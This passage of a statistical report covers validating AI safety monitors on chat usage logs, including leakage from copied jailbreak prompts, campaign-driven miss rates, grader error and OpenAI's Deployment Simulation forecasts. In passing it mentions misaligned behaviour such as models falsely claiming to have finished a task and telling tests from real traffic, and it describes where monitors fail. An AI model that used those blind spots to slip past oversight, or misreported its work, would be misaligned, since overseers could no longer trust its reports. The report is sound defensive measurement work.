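Random folds overestimated performance overall, and blocked folds removed most of this bias. The difference in accuracy between the two was statistically significant, but that between the best blocked scheme and the best forward scheme was not. For Albanian, which had poor-quality labels, random folds overstated the score by 0.206, although no actual score was above 0.21.

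Blocked folds had the smaller median error in 10 of the 13 languages. The exceptions were English, Portuguese and a combined set of Serbian, Croatian and Bosnian. Every scheme underestimated performance for Portuguese, where the topics of the tweets had changed radically. Random folds came closest, probably because they usually overestimate it, which cancelled part of this error.

A developer who runs both blocked folds and forward validation can't rely on the true value lying between the two estimates, even though blocked folds tended to be too optimistic and forward validation too pessimistic. The median errors of the blocked scheme in the table and of forward validation at nine to one had opposite signs in only seven of the 13 languages. In the study by Cerqueira and colleagues, blocked folds tended to be pessimistic, overestimating the model's error.

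Forward validation's pessimism is partly unavoidable, because it cannot both test on most of the log and train on most of it every time. Li (2026), in *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation*, expresses this as an inequality. Write $a$ for the share of the log in the smallest training set, $c$ for the share that is tested at least once, and $f$ for the largest share used as training data from after the start of a test block. Then

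$$a + c \le 1 + f$$

Forward validation has $f = 0$. If it tests on 40% of the log, its smallest training set can contain at most 60%. Five-fold blocked cross-validation trains on 80% of the log each time and tests on all of it across the five folds, which is possible only because the model tested on the first fold is trained entirely on later data.

### Training on the future

Many researchers reject, on principle, training on future data and testing on the past. *Temporal cross-validation impacts multivariate time series subsequence anomaly detection evaluation* (2025) calls the practice "unfathomable". *Series-wise Cross-validation for Global Time Series Forecasting* (2026) says it is a widely held view in forecasting that temporal order must be preserved.

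For stationary data, Li's results support a weaker rule, in which the bound on the harm from future training data depends on how close those data are to the test record and not on how much of them there is. On pure noise, which no model can predict, shuffled five-fold cross-validation gave a correlation of 0.32 between predictions and outcomes. Contiguous folds gave 0.004 with the same amount of future data.

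Noise can produce this result when the labels overlap in time, a problem that Li discusses for stock returns. It could also arise in a safety log. Suppose a monitor predicts each day whether a user will have an unsafe turn in the next seven days. Labels from successive days have six days in common, so training a classifier on Tuesday's label gives it most of the information in Monday's. Blocked folds limit the problem to the edges of each block, and a gap of a week removes the overlap. But the gap does not make past data representative if future usage is different.

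Albelali and Ahmed (2025), in *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting*, tested a related mistake with 1,462 daily temperatures. They trained a neural network to predict temperature from a window of up to ten previous days. In the leaky version, they created the windows before splitting the data, so a training window could share days with a test window. In the clean version, they split first. With ten unshuffled folds and forecasts three steps ahead, the leak lowered the RMSE from 2.89 to 2.30, or by 20.5%. With a single train-test split, the difference was typically below 5%.

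Leakage probably doesn't explain the whole 20.5% drop in RMSE. Each fold covers about 146 days, and only windows near its two ends share days with the training data. Even with ten-day windows, these windows make up about a sixth of the fold. If the errors are similar throughout the fold, predicting them all perfectly would lower the RMSE by only about 9%. Some other difference between the two versions must have contributed, so the drop is not a good estimate of the effect of leakage at block edges.

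Random splits can also change which model looks best. *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* (2026) used measurements taken every second on a Canadian ship. *Evaluating Near-Perfect Accuracy Claims in Machine-Learning-Based Leak Detection for Two-Phase Pipelines* (2026) summarises the results as showing that random splits of such strongly correlated data can overstate performance and change the ranking of models. The ship study uses "blocked" for a different scheme, which divides the log into three blocks, trains on the first 90% of each block and tests on the rest. That scheme measures performance within one voyage or season, whereas blocked cross-validation tests on one block after training on all the others.

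### Choosing the wrong model

Strong dependence can lead to choosing the wrong model even without leakage. Cooper and colleagues simulated a choice between two models, one of which lacked a useful predictor. When that predictor had a weak effect and dependence was strongest, record-by-record scoring selected the worse model almost every time. When the effect was four times as large, the choice was nearly always correct except under the strongest dependence.

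The failure came from scoring each record separately. When the researchers calculated this score from the true distribution of the data, without cross-validation, it still favoured the worse model under strong dependence. Scoring the whole test block jointly therefore largely fixes the problem where a wider gap can't, because a joint score also measures how well a model predicts the relationship between records.

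For example, suppose a model predicts that its errors on two successive days will have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Scoring each day separately gives errors of +1 and +1 the same score as errors of +1 and −1, because an error of −1 is as likely as one of +1 on any single day. But under the joint distribution, the first pair is about 13,000 times as likely as the second.

Very wide gaps and test blocks led to more wrong model choices because they left too little training data. Forward validation, which discards all later data, had the same problem and led to substantially more wrong choices than methods that keep some later data. Cooper and colleagues therefore doubt that excluding all future data is usually the best design for choosing a model. They recommend scoring each record separately when dependence is fairly weak and one model clearly wins, and scoring records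 jointly otherwise.

They tested forecasts of numerical series, scoring them with a measure based on the logarithm of the predicted probability. They expect many of their conclusions to hold for other scores, but the experiment doesn't show how often a developer would choose the wrong harm classifier by comparing miss rates.

### New conditions or familiar ones

Ecologists disagree about whether blocking makes estimates too pessimistic. Their records often resemble one another because they come from nearby places, similar times or related species. Roberts, Thuiller, Warton and colleagues (2017) urged researchers to block their data, because cross-validation that ignores this structure seriously underestimates a model's error. One reason they give is that the model's errors often remain dependent on one another. Whether such dependence remains also determines whether random folds are valid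 for autoregressive models. Wadoux and colleagues (2021) argued that blocking can overestimate a model's error.

Each side can be right, depending on where the model will be used. If a forest map mainly needs predictions for places between surveyed sites, removing every nearby site from the training data makes the test harder than the real task. Random folds make the test too easy if the same model has to predict for a forest nobody has surveyed.

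Suppose a safety monitor misses 10% of violations by users who were in its training log and 30% of violations by new users. If returning users commit 80% of next month's violations, the monitor will miss 14% overall. A test with random folds would give about 10%, because nearly every test user also has turns in the training data. A test on held-out users would give 30%. Each figure is correct for one group of users but not for next month's traffic as a whole. A developer who reports both can weight them by the expected share of violations from each group.

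Blocked folds give a result between the two, depending on how many users in a test block also appear in other blocks. Unlike forward validation, they can still make new users look too familiar. Someone who first appears in the middle of a test block and stays for months will have later turns in the training data, although a deployed monitor would have seen none of that person's turns.

The Twitter study measured performance on the tweets that came next, many of which may have been by people already in the training data. Mozetič and colleagues deliberately ignored retweets, replies and users' habits, and warn that even their measure of actual performance is therefore probably too high. Their results support using blocked folds to estimate performance on the same platform in the near future, but are much weaker evidence about performance on new users.

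### Rare violations

There appears to be no published comparison of splitting schemes on rare safety violations. Even in the Twitter study, the rarest label, negative, made up 26% of the data. *When Benchmarks Lie* tested malicious-prompt classifiers on data in which 47% of the samples were malicious. Several of its source datasets contained only malicious or only harmless samples, so a classifier could often get the right answer in random folds by recognising the source.

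Random folds probably give optimistic estimates for rare violations too, since near-copies cause leakage however common the violations are. They may overstate the share of violations caught more than they understate the share of false alarms, if a few users and copied prompts account for most violations while safe turns are more varied. Blocked folds prevent leakage from copies of a jailbreak prompt only if the prompt circulates for less time than a block lasts.

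The size of the bias is unlikely to carry over to logs where violations are rare, because a small change in an error rate can have very different consequences there. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of violations and raises a false alarm on 1% of safe turns. Its alarms are correct 99% of the time if 47% of turns are violations, but only 8% of the time if 0.1% are. If leakage makes the false-alarm rate look like 0.5%, the 99% barely changes but the 8% rises to 15%, so false alarms appear to waste far less of reviewers' time than they do.

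The schemes are also hard to compare because violations are rare. If a monitor catches 80% of violations and a leaky test gives an estimate of 85%, detecting the difference takes about 460 violations in the test and another 460 in the hidden period. If 0.1% of turns are violations, a developer would have to grade about 460,000 turns for each, and more if the violations are clustered. With a smaller log, the developer could easily rank the schemes in the wrong order by chance.

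Many test blocks may contain no violations. With ten violations spread at random over ten blocks, each block has a 35% chance of containing none. If all ten come from one user on one afternoon, nine of the blocks will probably contain none. The share of violations caught is undefined in a block without violations, so the analyst has to add up the counts from all blocks before calculating it.

*Series-wise Cross-validation for Global Time Series Forecasting* reports that earlier comparisons for forecasting consider either one series at a time or series linked by location. A harm classifier also differs from these cases because it learns from thousands of people's histories at once.

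## How would one apply these methods to the logs of an AI system?

A developer applying these methods to a usage log has to decide what to hold out, discard and refit. The procedure below is for a fitted component, such as a monitor that flags harmful turns. Each step has precedents in other fields, but the combination is a proposal.

1. Name the target, meaning the future traffic and the metric.
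2. List every component that anyone fitted or tuned on the log.
3. Cut the log into test blocks by clock time.
4. Divide the users into groups, and keep all of a user's conversations on one side of each split.
5. Remove near-duplicates of test records from the training data.
6. Make the gap at least as long as the longest common burst of related records.
7. Refit every component within each split, including thresholds.
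8. Pool the results, compute an upper bound from the variation between blocks, and report the worst block beside the average.

### The target and the fitted components

The quantity to estimate could be the share of harmful turns in next month's consumer chats that the monitor will miss. The developer should also specify how often it will retrain the monitor on new data, because this affects how much of the harmful traffic will be unlike the monitor's training data.

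The log may not cover all of the target traffic. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses reasoning models to grade production conversations, but only those of users who let the company use their data to improve its models. People who opt out may use the system differently.

The fitted components include the classifier, its alarm threshold, the calibration of scores, any list of banned phrases compiled from past incidents, and any examples from the log in the grader's instructions. Rescaling a feature also counts as fitting. *Temporal Context-Aware Spam Detection Using Transformer-Based NLP Models* (2026) rescales timestamps using the earliest and latest ones in the whole dataset, which includes the test messages, though the effect there is probably tiny.

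Using the whole log to choose features is riskier. In *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, Schessl (2026) tested 113 possible links between features of conversation turns and labels for manipulation. Of the 65 links that passed the usual test, 30 failed after the analysis allowed for dependence within conversations. The data came from only four users, so the proportion may differ elsewhere. Still, a developer who treats turns as independent when choosing features will probably choose some useless ones.

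Some components cannot be refit. If the monitor is built on a language model that was trained on conversations from the log, every split has leakage, however wide the gap. In that case, only test blocks from after the model's training data ends are clean.

### Blocks, near-duplicates and the gap

Test blocks and gaps should have fixed lengths in clock time, because a fixed number of turns covers less time when traffic is heavy. Suppose a system normally logs 50,000 turns a day, and the developer discards 100,000 turns on each side of a test block to get a two-day gap. If an attack raises traffic to 400,000 turns a day, the gap shrinks to six hours at the time when the logs contain the most related turns.

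Exact matching misses many near-duplicates. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks*, examined ten datasets that represent malware programs as images. The creators of one dataset had already removed identical program files, but 14.9% of its test images still matched a training image pixel for pixel. Files that differ only in details such as a signature can produce the same image. Larson and Leach then removed near-duplicates by comparing the images and retrained classifiers on seven of the datasets. Accuracy fell by 3.7 to 10.5 percentage points on five and did not drop significantly on the other two.

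Exact matching misses prompts that differ only by a name or an extra space. A developer can instead convert each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and link prompts with similar embeddings. *bioLeak* (2026) points out that the result depends on the representation, the matching rule and the similarity threshold. Larson and Leach checked their threshold by counting linked pairs with different labels. On five datasets, at most 0.15% of linked pairs had different labels, compared with 50–99% of random pairs. This check is less reliable for prompts, since changing one word in a template can turn a harmless request into a harmful one.

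The developer then merges linked prompts into groups, so that if prompt A matches B and B matches C, all three are in one group. In each split, the developer removes from the training data every record whose group also appears in the test block. The test block is left unchanged, so popular prompts keep their weight.

The developer can also use these groups to choose the gap, by measuring the time between the first and last record of each group and choosing a gap at least as long as, say, 95% of those times. Some prompts circulate for months, which is too long for a practical gap, but removing near-duplicates deals with those. The gap is still necessary because people in a coordinated campaign may word their prompts too differently for the search to link them.

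The share of the log used for training limits how wide the gap can be. Li proves that if every split trains on at least 80% of a 28-day log, and some training data come from after a test block, then at least one training record is within 5.6 days after a test record. A developer who needs a ten-day gap on both sides of each test block must accept smaller training sets or collect a longer log.

### Splitting by time and by user

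Splitting the logs by time alone can leave a returning user's records in both the training and test sets, while splitting by user alone can leave copied prompts and the effects of a common shock in both.

The WildChat log gives some idea of how often each kind of leakage could occur. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) used it to estimate whether users abandon a chat after the model refuses a request, by pairing similar prompts, one refused and one answered. In the three largest sets of risky conversations, both prompts came from the same internet address in 77–84% of pairs and from the same calendar month in 85–96%. Splitting the log by address could therefore still separate the two prompts in 16–23% of pairs, and splitting it by month could separate them in 4–15%.

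To split by both, the developer tests on one group of users in one block of time, and trains on the other groups outside that block and its gaps. With five user groups, weekly blocks and two-day gaps, one split of a 28-day log looks like this:

```
           week 1   week 2   week 3   week 4
group A    .......  .......  TTTTTTT  .......
group B    #######  #####..  .......  ..#####
group C    #######  #####..  .......  ..#####
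group D    #######  #####..  .......  ..#####
group E    #######  #####..  .......  ..#####
```

This split discards a lot of data. If the log contains 100,000 turns, spread evenly over days and groups, each fit uses about 48,600 turns for training and 5,000 for testing, and the other 46,400 or so are discarded. Splitting by time alone would leave about 60,700 for training, and splitting by user alone would leave 80,000. Testing on every turn takes 20 fits, one for each combination of group and week.

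A developer could instead test on a whole week at once and remove all of that week's users from the training data. This takes only four fits but may discard even more data. If those users send 80% of the turns in the other weeks, about 12,100 training turns remain.

*Predicting Mental Health Help-Seeking Behaviour on Reddit* (2026) uses a simpler split, training on 3,343 users who first appeared before 2022 and testing on 2,994 who appeared later. Such a split measures performance only on new users. A developer who adopts it should also drop any records the earlier users created after the cut-off date, so that the training and test data don't overlap in time.

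The more complicated split may make little difference. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) compared random folds with forward validation on 14 public datasets with real timestamps, using training sets of the same size. The AUC from random folds was only 0.023 higher on average, and it was higher on just 57% of the datasets. These datasets probably have little in common with a log full of coordinated attacks, but a developer can run the same check on its own log by comparing the split by time and user with random folds that have equally small training sets.

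### An example with two-day campaigns

Suppose all harmful turns in a log come from campaigns. In each campaign, many accounts make the same kind of attack at a steady rate for two days, but the wording varies too much for a near-duplicate search to link the attacks. Suppose also that a monitor misses 5% of harmful turns from campaigns in its training data and 40% of those from other campaigns.

Random folds put turns from nearly every campaign in the training data, so they give a miss rate of about 5%. Seven-day test blocks with a two-day gap on each side keep every tested campaign out of the training data, so they give a miss rate of about 40%.

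A gap that is too narrow gives an estimate between those from no gap and from a wide enough gap. With no gap, campaigns that cross the edges of a test block account for about one day's worth of harmful turns at each edge, or two-sevenths of the block's total, and the estimated miss rate is 30%. A one-day gap raises the estimate to 37.5%.

If half of future harmful turns come from campaigns in the training data, the monitor will miss $0.5 \times 5\% + 0.5 \times 40\% = 22.5\%$ of future harmful turns. Random folds then underestimate the miss rate by 17.5 percentage points, and blocks with a sufficient gap overestimate it by the same amount.

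That half-and-half mix is what the developer would get by retraining the monitor every two days, if labels are available immediately and campaigns never return. Other schedules give different miss rates:

| Time between retrainings | Harmful turns from campaigns in the training data | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 75% | 13.8% |
| 2 days | 50% | 22.5% |
| 7 days | 14% | 35.0% |
| 28 days | 4% | 38.8% |

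Slow labelling greatly increases the miss rate. If labels take a day to arrive, retraining every two days gives a miss rate of 35.6%, which is higher than that of weekly retraining with immediate labels.

A developer can estimate these rates by running forward validation with the planned retraining schedule and labelling delay. Alternatively, the developer can weight the 5% and 40% by the expected shares of traffic, as with returning and new users. Those shares can be estimated from past months, provided that attackers don't change their behaviour in response to the monitor.

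### Thresholds, upper bounds and the worst block

Setting an alarm threshold, like choosing between classifiers, needs an inner split within each training set. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) advises keeping groups together in the inner split too, whenever the tuning could exploit dependence within them. Suppose the developer in the campaign example wants a monitor that misses at most 5% of harmful turns. With random inner folds, the current threshold appears to meet this goal, so the developer keeps it. The outer test still correctly gives a miss rate of 40% on new campaigns, but the threshold suits only the old ones.

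If the threshold comes from a separate period, that period also needs a gap on each side. *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (2026) applies this to financial markets. Each split has a training period, followed by 140 discarded trading dates, 126 dates for setting thresholds, another 140 discarded dates, and 126 test dates.

After the last split, the developer adds up the harmful turns and the monitor's misses across all test blocks. In an invented example, a log has eight weekly blocks with 50 harmful turns each. The monitor misses 6 of the 50 in each of seven weeks and 38 in the week of a new campaign, so the overall miss rate is 80 out of 400, or 20%.

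If the turns were independent, the one-sided 95% upper bound would be 23%. But the weekly rates have a standard deviation of 22.6 percentage points, which gives a standard error of $22.6/\sqrt{8} = 8$ points. Multiplying this by 1.895, the value from Student's t distribution for eight blocks, and adding the result to the estimated rate gives an upper bound of 35%. This bound is also approximate, because a single week accounts for most of the variation.

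The worst block has a miss rate of 76%, far above the upper bound, which applies to the long-run average. Reporting the worst block lets readers see that the monitor usually misses 12% of harmful turns but can fail badly for a week. A monitor that misses 20% every week has the same average but may need a different response.

But a small block can look bad by chance. If a monitor has a 20% chance of missing each harmful turn, and each of eight blocks contains only ten harmful turns, the worst block will have a miss rate of about 39% on average. The developer should also report the number of harmful turns in the worst block.

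### Purging and embargo in finance

Overlapping labels, like those of the earlier monitor that looked seven days ahead, are common in finance. Li traces a remedy called purging to Marcos López de Prado's 2018 book *Advances in Financial Machine Learning*. Purging removes every training record whose label overlaps in time with a test record's label. An embargo also removes training records from a period just after the test block, in case events in that block have effects that outlast the labels.

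Suppose a monitor predicts each day whether a user will send a harmful turn in the next two days. The diagram shows an invented 20-day log, with `p` for purged days and `e` for a two-day embargo:

```
purging and embargo    ######ppTTTTppee####
hv-block with h = 4    ####....TTTT....####
```

The developer can work out the width of the purge from the definition of the label, but can only estimate the dependence in the data that the gap in hv-block cross-validation has to cover.

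Features that summarise past activity require a longer purge. *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* requires the purge to be longer than the feature window and the forecast horizon combined. A monitor that uses a person's last seven days of chats to predict the next three days would need a purge of more than ten days.

Many safety labels concern only a single response, so they don't overlap and purging removes nothing. That leaves only the embargo, which doesn't prevent leakage from data before the test block. In the campaign example, a two-day embargo after each seven-day block would give a miss rate of 35%, compared with 40% for a gap on both sides.

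Some financial studies already discard data on both sides of each test interval; *Learning Financial Networks with High-frequency Trade Data* (2022), for example, removes five days from each side. This approach is closely related to hv-block cross-validation, and *hv-Block Cross Validation is not a BIBD* lists finance among the fields where hv-block or similar ideas are coming back into use.

### Correcting an automated grader with human labels

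A careful split doesn't help if the grades are wrong. Automated graders can make the same mistake thousands of times, and grading more responses would not average it out. Kireyev compared two judges of whether a response was a refusal, one based on GPT-5.4-mini and the other the open-weight classifier WildGuard. They agreed on 89% of first responses. But for GPT-4o-mini's general traffic, WildGuard counted 82% of the main labelling's refusals as compliance, compared with 4% to 24% for the other 12 sets of conversations in the main analysis. One likely reason is that GPT-4o-mini often refuses softly, for example by declining a request and offering something else.

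Errors that the grader and the monitor share are especially misleading. Suppose a log contains 100 harmful turns, of which the grader finds 80. The monitor catches 76 of those 80, so its measured miss rate is 5%. If it catches only 5 of the 20 that the grader overlooked, its true miss rate is 19%. Neither a gap between training and test data nor a different split would reveal the difference.

Better graders reduce the problem. Sheahan found that GPT-5's severity ratings were closer to those of human experts than the ratings of OpenAI's older models o3 and o1. Measuring the remaining error still requires human labels, on a sample that includes turns neither the grader nor the monitor flagged.

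Prediction-powered inference combines a small sample of human labels with automated grades for the whole log. Write $f_i$ for the automated grade of turn $i$ and $Y_i$ for the human label. With $n$ labelled and $N$ unlabelled turns, the estimated violation rate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{\text{unlabelled}} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{labelled}}\big(Y_i - \lambda f_i\big)$$

The analyst chooses $\lambda$ to make the estimate as precise as possible. At $\lambda = 0$, the estimate uses only the human labels. At $\lambda = 1$, it is the grader's rate on the unlabelled turns plus the difference between the human and grader rates on the labelled turns. If the grader flags 2.0% of unlabelled turns and 2.2% of labelled turns, while humans mark 3.2% of the labelled turns as unsafe, the estimate is $2.0 + (3.2 - 2.2) = 3.0\%$.

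The usual error bar for this estimate assumes independent turns. Broska and Howes (2026), in *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference*, derived one that allows any dependence within clusters, even when humans label only part of a cluster. They tested it on 67,062 frames from 2,266 Japanese news broadcasts, where a face-recognition system estimated how often the prime minister was on screen. The usual 95% intervals contained the true share in 25–54% of simulations. The cluster-robust intervals contained it in 93–95%, except in one setting with few labelled broadcasts, where they did so in 88%. Intervals based on face recognition alone did worst, at about 20%, because the system missed 18% of the prime minister's appearances.

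Spreading the labels over many clusters made the estimates more precise. When humans labelled 5% of the frames, concentrating the labels in whole broadcasts nearly doubled the typical error. For a usage log, this suggests labelling a few turns from each of many users instead of the full histories of a few users. The advantage is smaller if a reviewer has to read a whole conversation to judge one turn, because labelling its other turns then takes little extra work.

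The correction doesn't always make the error bar much narrower. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) presents GLIDE, a software library for such estimates. GLIDE's *Clustered data* guide works through a simulated log in which 10% of turns contain a hallucination (false information that the model made up):

| Labels used | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Automated judge, 800 conversations | 3.9% | 3.2–4.5% |
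| Humans, 40 conversations | 8.3% | 4.2–12.3% |
| Both | 8.4% | 4.8–12.1% |

The interval from the judge's labels alone is narrow but far from the true rate. Combining those labels with human labels corrects this error, but the interval is only about a tenth narrower than with human labels alone.

Broska and Howes's method handles only one level of clustering, so an analyst who clusters by user leaves out shocks that affect many users at once. It also requires that a turn's chance of being labelled not depend on its automated grade. Developers who label flagged turns more often, and weight each turn by the inverse of its chance of selection, therefore need another way to calculate the error bar, such as the block jackknife.

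Estimating a miss rate requires two corrected averages, the share of turns that are harmful and the share that are both harmful and missed. Dividing the second by the first gives the estimate, and the jackknife gives its standard error.

Reviewers may also keep labelling until the result looks good enough, which invalidates an ordinary confidence interval. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) develops intervals that stay valid when the decision to stop depends on the labels so far. GLIDE offers a similar option for monitoring a system in production.

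### Blocks with few or no violations

Dividing each test block by user group makes it even more likely that a block contains no violations. *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* uses a split only if it has at least 20 events in the training period and five each in the validation and test periods. A minimum like this prevents meaningless results, such as a 100% miss rate based on a single violation. But dropping the blocks with few violations from a safety log could make the results unrepresentative, for instance if the monitor works better on large attacks than on isolated ones.

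Merging neighbouring blocks until each has enough violations avoids dropping any data. The developer should choose the minimum number of violations per block before looking at the monitor's results. But merging leaves fewer blocks, which makes the standard error less reliable.

A block with many violations may contain only one independent event. Suppose a monitor catches all 600 harmful turns in a log, but these turns come from 12 campaigns. If campaigns are independent and the monitor either catches or misses each one entirely, the 95% upper bound on the share of campaigns it misses is $1 - 0.05^{1/12} \approx 22\%$. Treating the 600 turns as independent would give a bound of 0.5%.

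### Missing identifiers and changing versions

Privacy filters often delete the information needed to split a log. LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public log of about a million conversations, has no user identifiers or timestamps, so a developer can't split it by user or by time. Kireyev instead grouped conversations that had near-duplicate prompts.

WildChat includes hashed internet addresses, so Kireyev could compare this substitute with clustering by address. The intervals from prompt groups were narrower than those from addresses in five of nine sets of conversations and wider in the other four. The largest difference was for GPT-3.5 Turbo, where a refusal was estimated to make users 8.2 percentage points more likely to continue. The 95% interval ran from 6.0 to 10.3 when conversations were treated as independent, from 0.3 to 16.0 with clustering by prompt group, and from −5.9 to 22.2 with clustering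 by address. Only the interval from clustering by address included zero. Clustering by prompt group is therefore better than assuming independence, but it can miss much of the dependence between one person's conversations.

A developer who controls the log can randomly assign each user to one of five groups before the filter runs and keep only the group number. This number reveals little about any one user, because about a fifth of all users share it. It lets the developer split the data by user, but not calculate standard errors clustered by user. If the log uses pseudonyms that change every month, the same person can appear in both the training and test data under different names.

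The log should also record which version of the model produced each response. If the estimate is for the current version, the test blocks should contain only its responses, although responses from older versions may still be useful for training. The developer should grade the whole log with one version of the grader, since a change of grader can look like a change in the system's behaviour.

Separating a log by model version does not make each part stationary. In each of Kireyev's WildChat sets, at least 99.7% of conversations came from one dated version. Even so, GPT-4 Turbo's refusal rate in one set rose from 8.4% in November 2023 to 25.4% in March 2024, apparently because users were sending different prompts.

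## What happens when usage or the system changes over time?

Blocked and hv-block cross-validation rely on the log being stationary, so that any stretch of it can represent any other, including next month's. Changes in what people ask, who is asking or the system itself break this assumption, and a wider gap between the training and test data doesn't restore it.

### How usage logs change

Drift is a gradual change in usage. Writing tasks made up 53.7% of Australian conversations in WildChat in November 2023 and were still above half in March 2024, but *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) reports that usage broadened over time towards conversational, reflective and personal topics.

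Usage can also change when the product changes. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) compared the topics that participants raised with two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and the newer GPT-4o. With GPT-4o, the share of programming was 52% lower, while roleplay's share was 186% higher and mental health's was 19% higher. Testing a monitor mainly on GPT-3.5 traffic would therefore have included little roleplay.

Some changes in usage are seasonal, meaning that they recur. *Investigating Student Interaction Patterns with Large Language Model-Powered Course Assistants* (2025) found that questions to an AI assistant for computer science courses peaked before midterm and final exams and fell during the autumn break. Fewer than 50 conversations took place before dawn in the whole semester. *ShareChat* (2025) found similar daily patterns on several chatbot platforms. Test blocks of whole weeks average over daily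 and weekly cycles, but averaging over a yearly cycle takes several years of data. With a log that runs only from September to December, an analyst can't tell an exam season from a lasting trend.

A burst of similar queries can look like drift. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) removed more than 800 nearly identical writing queries that one user had sent in a single day. In a later version of WildChat with 4.8 million conversations, Hicke and Tomlinson found huge spikes of prompts built from identical templates, for jobs such as translation, and left out everything from September 2024 onwards. Researchers who study ordinary chats can drop such records, but a developer who wants the violation rate of all traffic has to keep them.

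### Long memory

Under first-order autocorrelation, the correlation between records falls by the same factor with every step. With long memory, it falls only as a power of the distance:

$$\rho(k) \approx C\,k^{2d-1}, \qquad 0 < d < 0.5$$

These correlations fade so slowly that their sum is infinite. A log with long memory can still be stationary, but it lacks the weak dependence that blocks and gaps rely on. At $d = 0.3$, doubling the gap from one week to two lowers the correlation by only 24%. Collecting more data also helps less than usual, because the variance of the average falls in proportion to $n^{2d-1}$ instead of $1/n$. Making the log four times as long reduces the standard error by only 24%, compared with 50% under weak dependence.

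Lasting user habits could produce something close to long memory. Hicke and Tomlinson cite a study of WildChat in which users developed their ways of expressing themselves within their first three to five conversations. In the Copilot data, most people were active on few days and a small number were active on very many. Mixing short-lived and long-lived users gives a correlation that fades quickly at first and then very slowly.

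Long memory is hard to distinguish from drift in a short log, because both produce long stretches in which the violation rate stays above or below its average. The distinction matters for forecasting because the rate may never return to its old level after drift, but eventually will in a stationary log with long memory.

### Why two-sided blocks mislead

Suppose an invented log covers 12 weeks, with the same number of harmful turns in each. The developer releases a new model at the end of week 9, and from then on attackers use a new kind of prompt. The monitor misses 10% of the old attacks. It misses 40% of the new ones if its training data contain none of them, and 15% if the data contain at least five days of them. With weekly test blocks and a two-day gap, the miss rates are:

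| Week tested | Blocked cross-validation | Forward validation |
|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | 10% | not tested |
| 7–9 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 15% | 40% |
| 11–12 | 15% | 15% |

Blocked cross-validation gives an average miss rate of 11.3%. This estimate is too low because nine of the 12 test weeks measure performance on attacks that have stopped. If nothing else changes, the monitor will miss 15% of next week's attacks.

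Blocked cross-validation also hides what happened in week 10. When week 10 is the test block, the monitor has already trained on weeks 11 and 12, which contain the new attacks. The deployed monitor had no such data and missed 40%. The developer would want to know in advance that it may do as badly after the next release.

### Forward validation and its cost

Forward validation trains only on the past, so it does show the 40%. Its average over the six test weeks is 16.7%, which is also wrong for next week. The weekly results are more useful than their average because they show that the monitor fails after a release and then recovers.

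The gap should be at least as long as the delay before new labels can reach the monitor. If labels take nine days to arrive, a nine-day gap raises the estimate for week 11 to 40% as well, which matches what would happen in deployment. *Evaluating machine learning models in non-standard settings* (2023) used such a gap in a simulation of drifting data, where one scheme trained on the first six seasons, skipped the seventh and tested on the eighth.

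A form of forward validation did best on the non-stationary series that Cerqueira and colleagues tested. However, *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) warns that it can also mislead, and that the right procedure depends on the type of non-stationarity. Sometimes the analyst can remove the change before validating. For example, if a forecast of daily violation rates uses only past rates, and the only change is a regular weekday pattern, subtracting that pattern may leave a stationary series on which ordinary cross-validation works.

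Forward validation also uses the data inefficiently. *Forecasting* (2020) notes that this is true even when the analyst tests on several successive periods instead of one, and that the approach may not suit small datasets. In the invented log, the analyst tests on only six of the 12 weeks, and only week 10 shows how well the monitor handles a release.

A developer needs data from several releases to learn about releases in general. Suppose a year's log contains four releases, and the monitor misses 40%, 20%, 35% and 25% of harmful turns in the week after each. The average is 30%, and treating the four results as independent gives a 95% interval from about 15% to 45%. As with shocks that affect whole days, grading more turns would barely narrow the interval.

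### OpenAI's Deployment Simulation

OpenAI has run a forward test on violation rates from its own logs. In June 2026, OpenAI presented Deployment Simulation, a method for forecasting how often a new model will misbehave once it is released. Williams and colleagues describe the steps:

1. Sample user turns uniformly from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to and including the sampled turn.
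2. Let the new model write the next response.
3. Search these responses for new kinds of misbehaviour with an automated audit.
4. Fix a grading procedure for each known kind, and use the share of flagged responses as the forecast.
5. After the release, run the same graders on real traffic and compare.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The sample left out users who don't share their data, business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with file attachments. The graders covered 11 categories of harmful content, such as harassment, and nine of misaligned behaviour, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

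Replaying real conversations also makes a test harder for the model to recognise. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.1% of the simulated ones as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and at least 98.9% of those from traditional evaluations.

The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were outcome-blinded, so the researchers fixed them before looking at the results. They registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic, registered new forecasts on 20 April, and did not look at the outcomes until 21 April. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

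### How accurate the forecasts were

Deployment Simulation was good at predicting the direction of large changes. Williams and colleagues compared it with Challenging Prompts, a benchmark of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, the rate of a type of harmful content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Deployment Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them and the benchmark in 7. Across all 27 cases, including small changes, Deployment Simulation was correct in 20 and the benchmark in 16.

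The 13 cases provide less evidence than 13 independent trials would, because they come from only three releases and one release can affect several categories at once. Only four are from the outcome-blinded forecasts for GPT-5.4, where the simulation was right in all four and the benchmark in two. Three of the benchmark's six errors were on extremism, where none of the models gave unsafe responses in the benchmark, so it predicted no change.

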